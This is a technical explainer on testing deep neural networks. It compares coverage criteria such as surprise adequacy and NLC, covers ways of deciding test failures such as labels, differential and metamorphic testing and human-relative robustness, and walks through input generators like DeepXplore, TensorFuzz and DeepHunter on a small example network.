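Boundary coverage records whether an output left its training range, but not by how much. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy to measure how far the network's response to a test lies from its responses to the training data. They list the outputs of the chosen neurons in an activation trace, which is (0.1, 0, 0.2) for input c.

Distance-based surprise compares two distances:

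DSA = distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class ÷ distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class

Suppose the training data consist only of a and b. The network puts c in class 0, so the nearest training trace of that class is b's, at a distance of 0.73. The distance from b's trace to a's is 0.99, so c's surprise is 0.73 divided by 0.99, or 0.74. The point (0.3, 0.9), which is very similar to b, has a surprise of only 0.10.

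Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces surround the test's trace:

LSA = −log of the average of K(test trace − training trace) over the training traces

K is a bell curve, highest where the two traces coincide. For classifiers, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only training traces of the predicted class. If b is the only such trace and the bell curve has a width of 0.2, the score of c is 6.6 higher than the score of (0.3, 0.9), so the estimated density at c is about 750 times lower. Halving the width raises the difference in scores to 26.5. In their experiments, they set the width using a standard statistical rule.

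The likelihood calculation becomes numerically unreliable when it includes all neurons, so testers have to choose a layer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also drop neurons whose outputs hardly vary in training. This filter saves time but can hide faults. If no training input had switched on h3, for example, the filter would remove the neuron that causes the fault.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of layer. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Kim, Feldt and Yoo tried to tell adversarial examples from ordinary pictures by their likelihood-based surprise. A score of 100 per cent meant perfect separation, and 50 per cent was no better than guessing. For one kind of attack, the score was 99.48 per cent with the first layer they tried but 37.96 per cent with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were less surprising than the ordinary pictures.

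To turn surprise into coverage, testers set an upper bound, divide the range below it into equal buckets and count the buckets that contain at least one test:

surprise coverage = buckets with at least one test ÷ all buckets

With four buckets covering distance-based surprise up to 2, c and (0.3, 0.9) fall into different buckets and reach 50 per cent coverage. Raising the upper bound to 4 puts them in the same bucket and lowers coverage to 25 per cent. The bound is necessary because extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animals. But Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose it by hand in their experiments, and for the likelihood version it ranged from 5 for a steering network to 2,000 for a digit classifier. Each test fills only one of their 1,000 buckets, so full coverage needs at least 1,000 tests.

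Distance-based surprise also depends on boundaries between classes, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo apply it only to classifiers. For a network that outputs a steering angle, they use likelihood-based surprise.

### Neural Coverage

All these criteria convert continuous neuron outputs into something countable, and most consider neurons one at a time. Yuan and colleagues argue that both practices lose information, since neurons in a layer respond to an input jointly. They list eight requirements for a better criterion. It should describe neuron outputs as continuous values, account for their correlations, and reflect both the shape and the density of their distribution. It should also run as matrix operations, take little computation to update with each new test, need no settings from the tester, and be able to use training data.

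Their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses covariance. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons:

layer value = sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j ÷ m²

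NLC is the sum of these values over all layers. For the hidden layer of the small network, inputs a and b give h1 and h2 a variance of 0.1225 each and a covariance of −0.1225. h3 is always 0, so it contributes nothing. The absolute values of the four non-zero entries add up to 0.49, and dividing by 9 gives 0.054.

Adding c lowers this value to 0.043. Input c is the only test that switches on h3 and the only one that fails, but its h1 value lies between those of the other two, so it reduces the overall spread. Because variance can fall in this way, Yuan and colleagues update NLC only when it increases. This rule discards c when it is applied to the whole layer.

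### What each criterion needs

Yuan and colleagues timed most of these measures on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and ResNet50, after rewriting the older ones to run faster:

| Criterion | Needs training data | Settings to choose | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | Threshold | 2.3 s |
| k-multisection coverage | Yes | Number of sections | 8.3 s |
| Boundary coverage | Yes | None | 2.4 s |
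| Strong activation coverage | Yes | None | 2.3 s |
| Top-k coverage | No | k | 3.6 s |
| Top-k patterns | No | k | 431.5 s |
| Sign-sign coverage | No | None for single neurons | Not measured |
| Sun's other three criteria | No | Size of a change in value | Not measured |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Yes | Layer, variance filter, width, buckets, bound | 37.3 s |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Yes | Neurons, buckets, bound | 432.5 s |
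| NLC | Optional | None | 4.4 s |

These measurements require only the neuron outputs, not the network's weights. Neuron path coverage, a later criterion that traces the most influential neurons from layer to layer, requires the weights and the gradients that training uses to adjust them.

Most of the computation times are acceptable, but some become very long. Distance-based surprise compares every test with every training trace. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to measure one test set on ImageNet, which has about a million training pictures. A variant called Mahalanobis surprise avoids these comparisons by storing a table of covariances for each class. For ResNet50 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these tables would together hold about 760 billion numbers.

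### What a coverage criterion should satisfy

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues devote their 2026 review, published at the software engineering conference ICSE, to NLC. They argue that it lacks three properties that none of the eight requirements mentions:

- Adding tests should never lower coverage.
- The order of the tests should not matter.
- Coverage should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell how much remains and when to stop.

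Neuron coverage has all three properties automatically. Once a test activates a neuron, that neuron stays on the list of covered neurons, regardless of later tests. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final list, and the list can't grow beyond the number of neurons in the network.

The review illustrates the problem using a single neuron. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything that the smaller one did. Updating the value only when it would increase prevents this fall but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two tests are ignored and the value stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the value starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added, which is 37.5 per cent lower than the result for the same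 four tests in the first order.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues ran the test pictures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet through three image classifiers in 20 random orders. They compared the lowest NLC value with the highest:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% lower | 7.46% lower |
| VGG16 | 4.22% lower | 10.42% lower |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% lower | 8.74% lower |

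These are the gaps between the extremes of 20 runs, so two arbitrary orders will usually differ by less. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only about 1 per cent of the mean. Testers could fix the order to get the same number every time, but an improvement of a few per cent between two test sets would still mean little, since reshuffling one of them might have produced it.

The review finds no other criterion with the same defects, but cluster coverage also seems to depend on the order of the tests. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a test starts a new cluster if its outputs are further than a set distance from the existing clusters. If the set distance is 1 and three tests produce outputs of 0, 0.9 and 1.8 from a single neuron, they form two clusters in that order. If 0.9 comes first, they form only one, because both other outputs are within 1 of it.

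Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave NLC no maximum. They argue that coverage of a network isn't comparable to coverage of ordinary code. Tests can reach 100 per cent neuron coverage without exploring everything the network can do, so a maximum could mislead. They advise developers to push NLC as high as they can, but say there is no general rule for how many tests this takes, because it depends on the network and its training data. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that this leaves developers with no way of knowing when to stop, though they accept that a measure without a maximum can still guide an automatic test generator.

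A full score on a weak criterion is a poor reason to stop testing, as the small network shows, but the tester at least knows from it that every neuron has been on at least once. An NLC of 6,006, which Yuan and colleagues report for one ImageNet test set, has no such clear meaning.

The conflict comes partly from the requirements themselves, because a criterion that describes continuous outputs exactly, without thresholds, has nothing to count. Continuous measures that never fall as tests are added may still be possible, and the review suggests measuring volume. The simplest case is the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest outputs. For outputs of +10 and −10, the distance is 20, and it stays 20 when +5 and −5 are added, in any order. However, this measure ignores everything between the extremes.

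### What the sum of covariances leaves out

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also object to adding up the covariances. In one of their examples, three neurons have a variance of 4 each. In one case, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, the first and third have a covariance of 2, and the second is unrelated to both. The sum of absolute values, which counts each covariance twice, is 16 in both cases, so NLC can't distinguish a chain of three neurons from a single linked pair.

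They suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. It is 56 for the chain and 48 for the linked pair. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and doesn't fix the other defects. Another drawback is that the determinant is 0 whenever a neuron's output never varies or the layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. In the small network, it is still 0 after tests a, b and c.

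Adding up the layers causes another distortion, because the last layer dominates the total. In the review's experiments, it supplied more than 89 per cent of NLC for every network and data set. In the small network, if the output neuron counts as a layer, inputs a and b give it a variance of 0.49, which is 90 per cent of the total. The review concedes that this could be defended because deep layers hold the most meaningful features, but Yuan and colleagues meant NLC to represent all layers. Reporting each layer separately would solve the problem, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

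### The dispute over how to compare criteria

NLC did very well in the original experiments, but the review disputes how much those results prove. Kim and Yoo, who co-wrote the review, also invented surprise adequacy, one of the measures NLC outperformed, so the review's objections deserve a detailed look.

There is no agreed true value of coverage to check a criterion against, so Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose ranking they considered obvious. One was the original CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures. The other two contained 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies of only 100 of those pictures. The researchers reasoned that a good criterion should score the original set highest, because it is the most diverse, then the larger set of copies, then the smaller one. For ResNet50, NLC rose above its level on the training data by 1.03 for the original set, 0.47 for the larger set of copies and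 0.05 for the smaller one, which matches the expected order. k-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 8.5, 28.4 and 27.0 percentage points respectively, so both sets of copies scored higher than the original set.

The review answers that noisy copies look alike to a person but may still be diverse in the neuron outputs they produce, which are what structural coverage measures. This is a fair objection, though the experiment that supports it is less convincing. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compared histograms of neuron outputs and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen pictures gave almost the same average histogram as the full test set. But repeating 100 typical pictures 100 times each would leave their average histogram unchanged, so the comparison shows that the sample was representative but not that the noisy copies were varied.

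In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial examples should get higher coverage than ordinary test pictures because it reveals more failures. The review rejects this assumption because a set made up entirely of unusual cases may leave most normal behaviour untested. In ordinary software, too, one test that triggers a crash usually covers less code than a broad set of passing tests.

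Researchers disagree about the value of test pictures with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Yuan and colleagues changed 1,000 test pictures in this way and expected them to score below the full 10,000, since they caused no new errors. NLC gave the expected result. For one kind of change, however, boundary coverage of ResNet50 rose by 3.33 percentage points on the altered pictures and not at all on the full set, which suggests that boundary coverage responds to the alteration and not to failures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues consider such pictures valuable because they lie close to the point where the answer flips, so the network may misclassify them after its next retraining. They deliberately introduced faults into 101 copies of a network. The ordinary test set detected 44 of these copies and the altered pictures detected 46.

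A difference of two is small, and the review describes altering the original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered a sample of a tenth of it. The difference shows that the expected order isn't guaranteed, but not that altered pictures are generally better tests.

A separate experiment used NLC to guide the generation of new inputs, and the review calls its design sound. To compare criteria on fixed test sets, the review recommends using introduced faults or a series of sets in which each contains the one before. In such a series, a larger set must exercise at least as much of the network as a smaller one, however diversity is defined. Without its update rule, the NLC formula can get even this order wrong, as the outputs of +5 and −5 show.

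## Deciding whether a test has failed

Coverage measures what the tests exercised, whether or not the network's answers were right. The small network has a one-sentence requirement that defines which answers are failures. Perception tasks have no such requirement, so testers need a substitute. Every substitute sometimes flags a correct answer as a failure and sometimes misses a real failure.

### Labels from people

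The usual substitute is a label from a person, which is expensive and can be wrong. As networks get better, wrong labels cause a larger share of the reported failures. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the network misclassifies 1 per cent of the pictures, whether or not they are labelled correctly. It then answers correctly on 99 of the 100 mislabelled pictures, and the test counts all 99 as failures. On the other 9,900 pictures it makes 99 real mistakes, so half of the reported failures are false alarms.

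Testers can remove false failures caused by wrong labels if they recheck the 200 or so reported failures, which takes far less work than rechecking every label. But this doesn't help when the network has learned the labellers' mistake. For example, if the labellers marked people pushing bicycles as cyclists in both the training and the test data, the network's answer matches the label, so the test reports no failure and nobody rechecks the picture.

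People also disagree about what a test image shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed pairs of people computer-generated pictures of house numbers. In about a quarter of cases, the two disagreed on whether the picture showed a house number at all.

### Comparing networks

Differential testing runs several networks on the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible failure, so it doesn't need labels. Pei and colleagues built *DeepXplore* to search for inputs on which the networks disagree.

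This method misses errors that the networks share. Suppose two networks for a two-class task each misclassify 4 per cent of the pictures. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.16 per cent, and the comparison exposes almost every failure. If half of each network's errors fall on the same pictures, both are wrong on 2 per cent, and half of each network's failures go undetected. Networks trained on the same data may well share errors. A disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong, so a person still has to check the picture.

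### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) found that metamorphic testing was the most popular technique in the early literature.

For the small network, swapping x1 and x2 should reverse the class. Inputs a and b are swapped versions of each other and get different classes, as they should. But c and its swapped version (0.8, 0.9) both get class 0, so one of these answers must be wrong. Every point in the faulty triangle breaks the relation in this way, and a tester can detect this without labels. However, a network that always gave the wrong class would satisfy the relation everywhere, because the relation tests only whether the answers are consistent.

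Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, define relations for several vision tasks and apply their method to a rail inspection system. For a classifier, the simplest relation requires the same class before and after a shift, a rotation or a little noise. A finer one uses the scores that the network gives to the classes:

largest change in any class score ≤ tolerance

The printed formula has the inequality reversed, apparently by mistake. Suppose noise changes the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and background from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The predicted class is still pedestrian and the largest change in score is 0.15, so the network passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

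For object detectors, Chowdhury and D'Souza compare the class and position of each object and require every check to pass. This makes the combined test stricter than any single check. If each of 20 independent checks raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless changes, the combined test raises one on 18 per cent.

A steering network needs a tolerance in degrees, since a slightly darker picture of the same road should give nearly the same angle. Riccio and Tonella suggest an error threshold for such tasks but don't give a value. One way to set it is to find a lower and an upper limit:

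- **Lower limit:** Suppose the front-wheel angle varies by up to 0.3° between almost identical pictures. A smaller tolerance would raise false alarms all the time.
- **Upper limit:** Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 54 km/h. An error of 1° that lasts for one second moves it about 0.73 metres sideways. In the middle of its lane it might have 0.85 metres to spare on each side, which allows an error of about 1.2°.

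Any tolerance between 0.3° and 1.2° is defensible here. A tolerance of 5° would hide errors that take the car out of its lane in half a second. But the upper limit depends on how long the error lasts, and stored pictures can't show whether the network would correct itself in the next frame.

### How large a change the label can survive

Robustness testing requires the network to give the same label to every input within a small distance of a labelled one. This requirement can be wrong near a real boundary between classes. The points (0.30, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.30) are 0.014 apart but belong to different classes. The small network labels both correctly, but a robustness test with a distance of 0.02 would still report a failure.

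This rarely happens with photographs. But Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) object in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that people hardly notice these changes, while frost or poor light can alter a picture a great deal. They instead propose requiring that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

To see how this works, suppose a tester darkens a picture of a pedestrian in steps and shows each version briefly to a different group of 50 people. The numbers are invented:

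| Brightness kept | People who see the pedestrian | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 of 50 | pedestrian |
| 70% | 49 of 50 | pedestrian |
| 50% | 48 of 50 | pedestrian |
| 35% | 47 of 50 | no pedestrian |
| 25% | 41 of 50 | no pedestrian |
| 15% | 22 of 50 | no pedestrian |
| 8% | 5 of 50 | no pedestrian |

One person in 50 misses the pedestrian in the original image, so the standard is that 98 per cent of people see the pedestrian. At that rate, three or more people out of 50 would miss the pedestrian by chance about 8 per cent of the time, but nine or more almost never would. At the usual significance level of 5 per cent, it is therefore still fair to expect the network to give the original label at 35 per cent brightness, but not at 25 per cent.

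The network therefore has one failure, at 35 per cent. A tester who stopped at 50 per cent would miss it, and one who required the label down to 8 per cent would report four failures, three of them false alarms. Small groups also lead to more false alarms. If only five people saw each version and four of them recognised the pedestrian at 25 per cent, the drop would not be significant, and the tester would still require the label.

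Hu and colleagues point out that brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark picture and harder to see in a bright one, so this limit can't be a single brightness setting for all pictures. They instead measure visual change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, when no visual information is left. About 2,000 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. For photographs from ImageNet, the change at which accuracy fell significantly ranged from 0.48 for altered colours to 0.98 for one kind of blur. For brightness, the paper gives 0.87 in its table and 0.8 in its text.

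Hu and colleagues report that none of 13 networks met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but their test is almost impossible to pass. Adding noise to the pictures lowered ResNet50's accuracy only from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. To pass with the same margin of error, it would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5 per cent on the noisy pictures, one percentage point higher than on the originals.

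A later experiment avoids choosing a limit by comparing networks with people over the whole range of visual change. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,718 people and 14 kinds of alteration. No network fully matched people across the range. The comparison is fairer, but it produces an average, not a verdict on any single picture. The measure also works only for changes to pixels, such as noise and blur, not rotations.

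Recognition in a fifth of a second may also be the wrong human standard for a vehicle. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects the distances at which people detect objects on railway tracks. For an adult-sized target, these distances range from 147 to 600 metres, so a network that matches the lowest figure could still fall far short of the highest.

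Testers should write down whatever limit they choose. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends putting the range of conditions, such as the amount of camera noise, into the performance requirement. Pictures beyond the limit still matter for safety. If a picture at 8 per cent brightness doesn't contain enough information to show the pedestrian on the road, the car needs better headlights, another sensor or a lower speed.

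### Invalid inputs and changed labels

Many test inputs come from programs that alter a picture until the network's answer changes. The altered picture may no longer show anything meaningful, or it may now belong to another class. If the program turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 6, the network is right to answer 6.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not be one that could occur in use, since people can recognise a dog in a very unrealistic picture. They ran five generators on networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs, always starting from a picture of a 5 or a pizza. They had 220 people judge the resulting pictures, two people to each, and set aside those on which the two disagreed about validity.

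All the generated pictures counted as failures for the generators. The published percentages imply the following numbers of confirmed failures, where both people found the picture valid and the original label still applied:

| Generator | What it changes | Digits, of 100 | House numbers, of 100 | Pizzas, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, often strongly | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 98 | 35 | 19 |
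| Sinvad | Learned features | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | Learned features | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | Outlines of digits | 89 | 4 | Not tested |

For pictures of house numbers, people confirmed only 114 of 500 reported failures. Of Sinvad's 100, 67 were valid pictures, but only six of them still showed a 5. Someone comparing the generators by the number of reported failures would have learned very little about the network.

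### Automatic validity checks

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same data as the network under test. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the check rejects a picture if the difference between it and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold. DAIV sets the threshold using a collection of unrelated pictures, while SelfOracle sets it to give a chosen rate of false alarms on the training data.

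On average, the checks agreed with people on 78 per cent of the pictures, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people found most of the pictures valid, so a check that accepted everything would have done better:

| Check | Digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accepting every picture | 96% | 81% | 87% |

People judged 19 of the digits invalid, but DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all of them. DAIV rejected 138 valid digits and SelfOracle rejected 60, many of them legible digits with some noise on the normally black background. Both checks accepted every pizza image, including incoherent patchworks of familiar textures. Both checks measure how closely an image resembles the training data. They don't test whether it has a clear meaning or whether its label still applies.

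Researchers still use these checks. *XMutant* (2025) justifies using SelfOracle by citing the tool's high agreement with people, although the paper also includes questionnaires. For film reviews, it asks ChatGPT five times whether each text is positive, negative or invalid, and averages the results. Repetition reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

### Later studies with people

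*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up to the 2022 study, but it isn't an independent replication because the two share an author. It compared three kinds of image-generating network, with 364 people assessing the pictures, again two per picture. It left out automatic checks because they don't account for changed labels.

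The best generator depended on the data. With large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, people confirmed 37 of 87 failures from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many text-to-image tools, and 5 of 69 from an older type called a GAN. The paper's text gives 32 times as many preserved labels, but these figures give about seven times as many. With pictures of house numbers, the GAN did better: people confirmed 15 of its 83 failures and 4 of the diffusion model's 95.

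Searching more aggressively could reduce the number of useful tests. When the diffusion model made smaller changes to house numbers, it produced fewer reported failures (66 rather than 95), but people confirmed more of them (15 rather than 4).

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) provides similar evidence. When the generator was unrestricted, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 altered digits (44 per cent). Keeping the generator closer to typical pictures raised the share to 80 per cent at the best setting. With only 25 pictures, the true figure for the unrestricted generator could be anywhere from about 27 to 63 per cent.

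Riccio and Tonella excluded pictures on which the assessors disagreed, so their validity percentages leave out some of the most doubtful cases. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead lets people answer "Unsure" and reports the share of such answers, which is more informative.

Almost all of this evidence comes from public image datasets. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compares validity checks with the judgement of two independent labellers on industrial data. It is the first such evaluation that its authors know of.

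## Generating test inputs

Photographing and labelling new test inputs is slow, so researchers have written programs that generate them. Most of these programs start from a seed, an input the network handles correctly, and change it until the network gives a wrong answer or reaches a state no earlier test has reached. Some follow gradients, some make random changes and keep the promising results, some solve a set of inequalities, and some search over a picture's features instead of its pixels.

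Input a = (0.9, 0.2) is a convenient seed for the small network. It passes and leaves h3 off, while the fault appears only when h3 is on. The network fails on inputs inside the triangle with corners (1, 0.667), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), so a generator has to raise x2 from 0.2 to at least 0.667 to reach a failure.

### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how fast a number computed by the network changes when each input changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while a test generator keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

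DeepXplore, the generator that Pei and colleagues built, needs at least two networks for the same task. All of them must put the seed in the same class c. The program picks one network at random and tries to make it disagree with the others, while also activating a neuron that no test has activated so far. It does both by increasing a single number:

objective = sum of the other networks' scores for c − λ₁ × the chosen network's score for c + λ₂ × the output of the inactive neuron

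The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each goal counts. In outline, the program works like this:

```
repeat for each seed x until coverage reaches its target:
    c = the class that all networks give to x
    d = one network, picked at random
    repeat:
        n = a neuron that no test has activated
        g = gradient of the objective at x
        adjust g so that the picture stays realistic
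        x = x + step * g
        if d disagrees with the other networks:
            save x, update the coverage, go to the next seed
```

For the small network, the second network can be its repaired version, which ignores h3 and outputs x1 − x2. Both networks output 0.7 at a, and both outputs change in the same way around it. With λ₁ = 1 the two scores cancel out, so only the coverage term can move the input. Before the ReLU, the sum u of h3 is x1 + x2 − 1.5, which grows equally fast with either input. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both, here 0.25, but x1 can't exceed 1:

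| Step | Input | u of h3 | h3 | Small network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | (1.0, 0.45) | −0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

After two steps h3 is on, the networks disagree, and the small network is wrong.

This works only if the program takes the gradient before the ReLU. After the ReLU, h3 is 0 at a and at every point near it, so its gradient is zero and the search never leaves a. The published formula for DeepXplore uses the neuron's output, so it has a zero gradient for any ReLU neuron that is off. The search then activates the neuron only if the disagreement term happens to move the input to a point where the neuron is on.

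This may be one reason why the coverage term raised coverage so little. In three experiments with handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues raised the term's weight, λ₂, from 0 to 1. Neuron coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the program found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements. They still recommend the term because it made the generated pictures more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance from the seed, which also rises if all pictures change in the same way but more strongly.

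On a laptop, DeepXplore took about a second on average to find a disagreement between networks. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) objects that a method that compares several networks can't scale to the most advanced ones. But DeepXplore's 15 test networks included ResNet50, which has 94,059 neurons, and this suggests that size isn't the main obstacle. A bigger problem is that many projects have only one network for their task, or several that are too similar. When Pei and colleagues compared two networks whose training data differed in one picture out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When 10,000 pictures differed, it found one after 257 steps on average.

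An unrestricted gradient would add noise that no camera produces, so Pei and colleagues restrict it. To imitate a change in lighting, they average the gradient over the picture and make all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount. They imitate dirt on the lens with small black rectangles. One steering network correctly turned left when given a picture of a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version. For Android apps, the program may add but not remove entries in the file that declares an app's permissions and components, so that the app keeps working.

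### Random changes that accumulate

Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing also keeps a queue of altered inputs that reached something new and alters these again, so small changes can add up to a large one without using a gradient.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their program stores the activation trace (the outputs of chosen neurons) of every input in the queue. It counts a new input as new coverage if its trace is further than a distance L from all stored traces:

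```
queue = the seeds
repeat until time runs out:
    x = an input from the queue, preferably a recent one
    y = x with a small random change
    run the network on y
    if y meets the tester's definition of a failure: save y
    if no stored trace is within L of y's trace:
        add y to the queue and store its trace
```

Suppose each change can move x1 and x2 by at most 0.3. Then no single change to a can reveal the fault, because x2 reaches at most 0.5. But with L = 0.3, the program may keep (0.8, 0.45), whose trace (0.35, 0, 0) is 0.35 away from a's. Changing that input once more can produce (0.95, 0.72), where the output is −0.11 and the network fails.

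If L is 0.6 or more, no altered version of *a* is different enough to enter the queue, and the search gets no closer to the fault. Almost every input enters the queue if L is close to 0, so the queue no longer guides the search. Odena and Goodfellow leave the choice of L to the tester. They found that tracking only the last layer or the one before it often worked well.

Their experiments compared this queue with purely random changes. In the first, they built a numerical fault into a digit classifier, which made it output "not a number" for a few rare inputs. None of the pictures in the data set triggered the fault. The fuzzer found it in all ten runs, while random search failed in all ten, each with 100,000 samples. A gradient would help little here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number".

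The second experiment is useful for testing converted networks. A digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and its 16-bit version gave the same answers on all 10,000 test pictures. For 70 per cent of the pictures it started from, the fuzzer found a nearby picture on which the two versions disagreed, while random search with the same number of changes found none. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4, which is a lot if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The size of the change matters less here than in other tests, because the original network's answer can serve as the oracle and the picture's label doesn't have to stay correct.

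Odena and Goodfellow also tested a small language model that writes Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had made the model write six of ten forbidden words, and random search had made it write one. Both programs also made the model repeat words. Each program ran only once, so the difference is weak evidence that the fuzzer works better.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, put more effort into keeping pictures recognisable. Their program changes contrast, brightness, blur or noise as often as it likes, but it shifts, scales, shears or rotates a picture only once. It also limits how much the pixels may change in total:

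- If the share of changed pixels is below α, they may take any value.
- Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than β times the full range of 255.

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the program may change up to 15 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit by any amount, or any number of pixels by less than 51 grey levels. Fifteen pixels are enough for a short stroke, which could turn a 3 into something close to an 8. The rule therefore makes changed labels less common, but they are still possible.

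DeepHunter stores pictures in batches, because a network can process many at once, and keeps a whole batch if it raises coverage. Testers can choose from six coverage criteria. The program selects a batch less often the more times it has used that batch before. Within a batch, it tries more changes on pictures that are still far from the limit on how much they can change.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each coverage criterion on seven networks, up to the size of ResNet50. On average, k-multisection coverage rose from 28.8 to 75.8 per cent, boundary coverage from 0.4 to 10.8 per cent and neuron coverage from 28.3 to only 33.9 per cent. These rises are measured from the starting pictures, so they don't show how much was due to the guidance and how much to 24 hours of random changes.

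A coarse coverage criterion can keep a fuzzer from finding errors. In one run that used neuron coverage on the ResNet-20 network, no new batch raised coverage after the first 24. The queue stopped growing, so every further picture was only one change away from a stored one, and the program found no errors. The other five criteria led to between 6,100 and 7,900 reported errors on the same network.

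Researchers are still developing fuzzers. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents one that works with batches of inputs and adapts the size of the changes it makes to them.

### Solving for the input

Huang and colleagues point out that fuzzing can't guarantee meeting a particular test objective, such as activating one chosen neuron. Symbolic methods instead calculate a suitable input. For any fixed pattern of active neurons, a ReLU network is a linear formula, so finding the nearest input with that pattern is a linear program. A linear program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

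To switch on h3 starting from a, a tester runs the network on a and notes the pattern: h1 on, h2 off, h3 off. The tester then reverses the entry for h3 and writes the new pattern as inequalities. The number to minimise is d, the larger of the two changes to the inputs:

```
minimise d subject to
    -d <= x1 - 0.9 <= d
    -d <= x2 - 0.2 <= d
    0 <= x1 <= 1  and  0 <= x2 <= 1
    x1 - x2 >= 0          (h1 stays on, h2 stays off)
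    x1 + x2 - 1.5 >= 0    (h3 switches on)
```

The solution is (1.0, 0.5), with d = 0.3. The inputs have to grow by 0.4 in total, but x1 can contribute only 0.1. At this exact point h3 is still 0, so in practice the last constraint needs a tiny margin.

The output there is 0.5, which correctly gives class 1, so the test covers h3 but misses the fault. To find the fault, the tester must also require the output to change. While h1 and h3 are on, the output is 3 − x1 − 3·x2, so the additional constraint is 3 − x1 − 3·x2 ≤ 0. The nearest solution is now (1.0, 0.667), where the output reaches 0 and the answer becomes class 0. The gradient search went slightly further than necessary, to (1.0, 0.7).

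If a linear program has no solution, no input with the chosen activation pattern meets the tester's requirements, but an input with another pattern still might. Suppose the tester asks for a negative output near the input a while all three hidden neurons keep their states. The output is then x1 − x2, which must be at least 0 for h1 to stay on, so no input qualifies. But the input (1.0, 0.7), which has a different pattern, gives a negative output. A large network has too many patterns to try them all.

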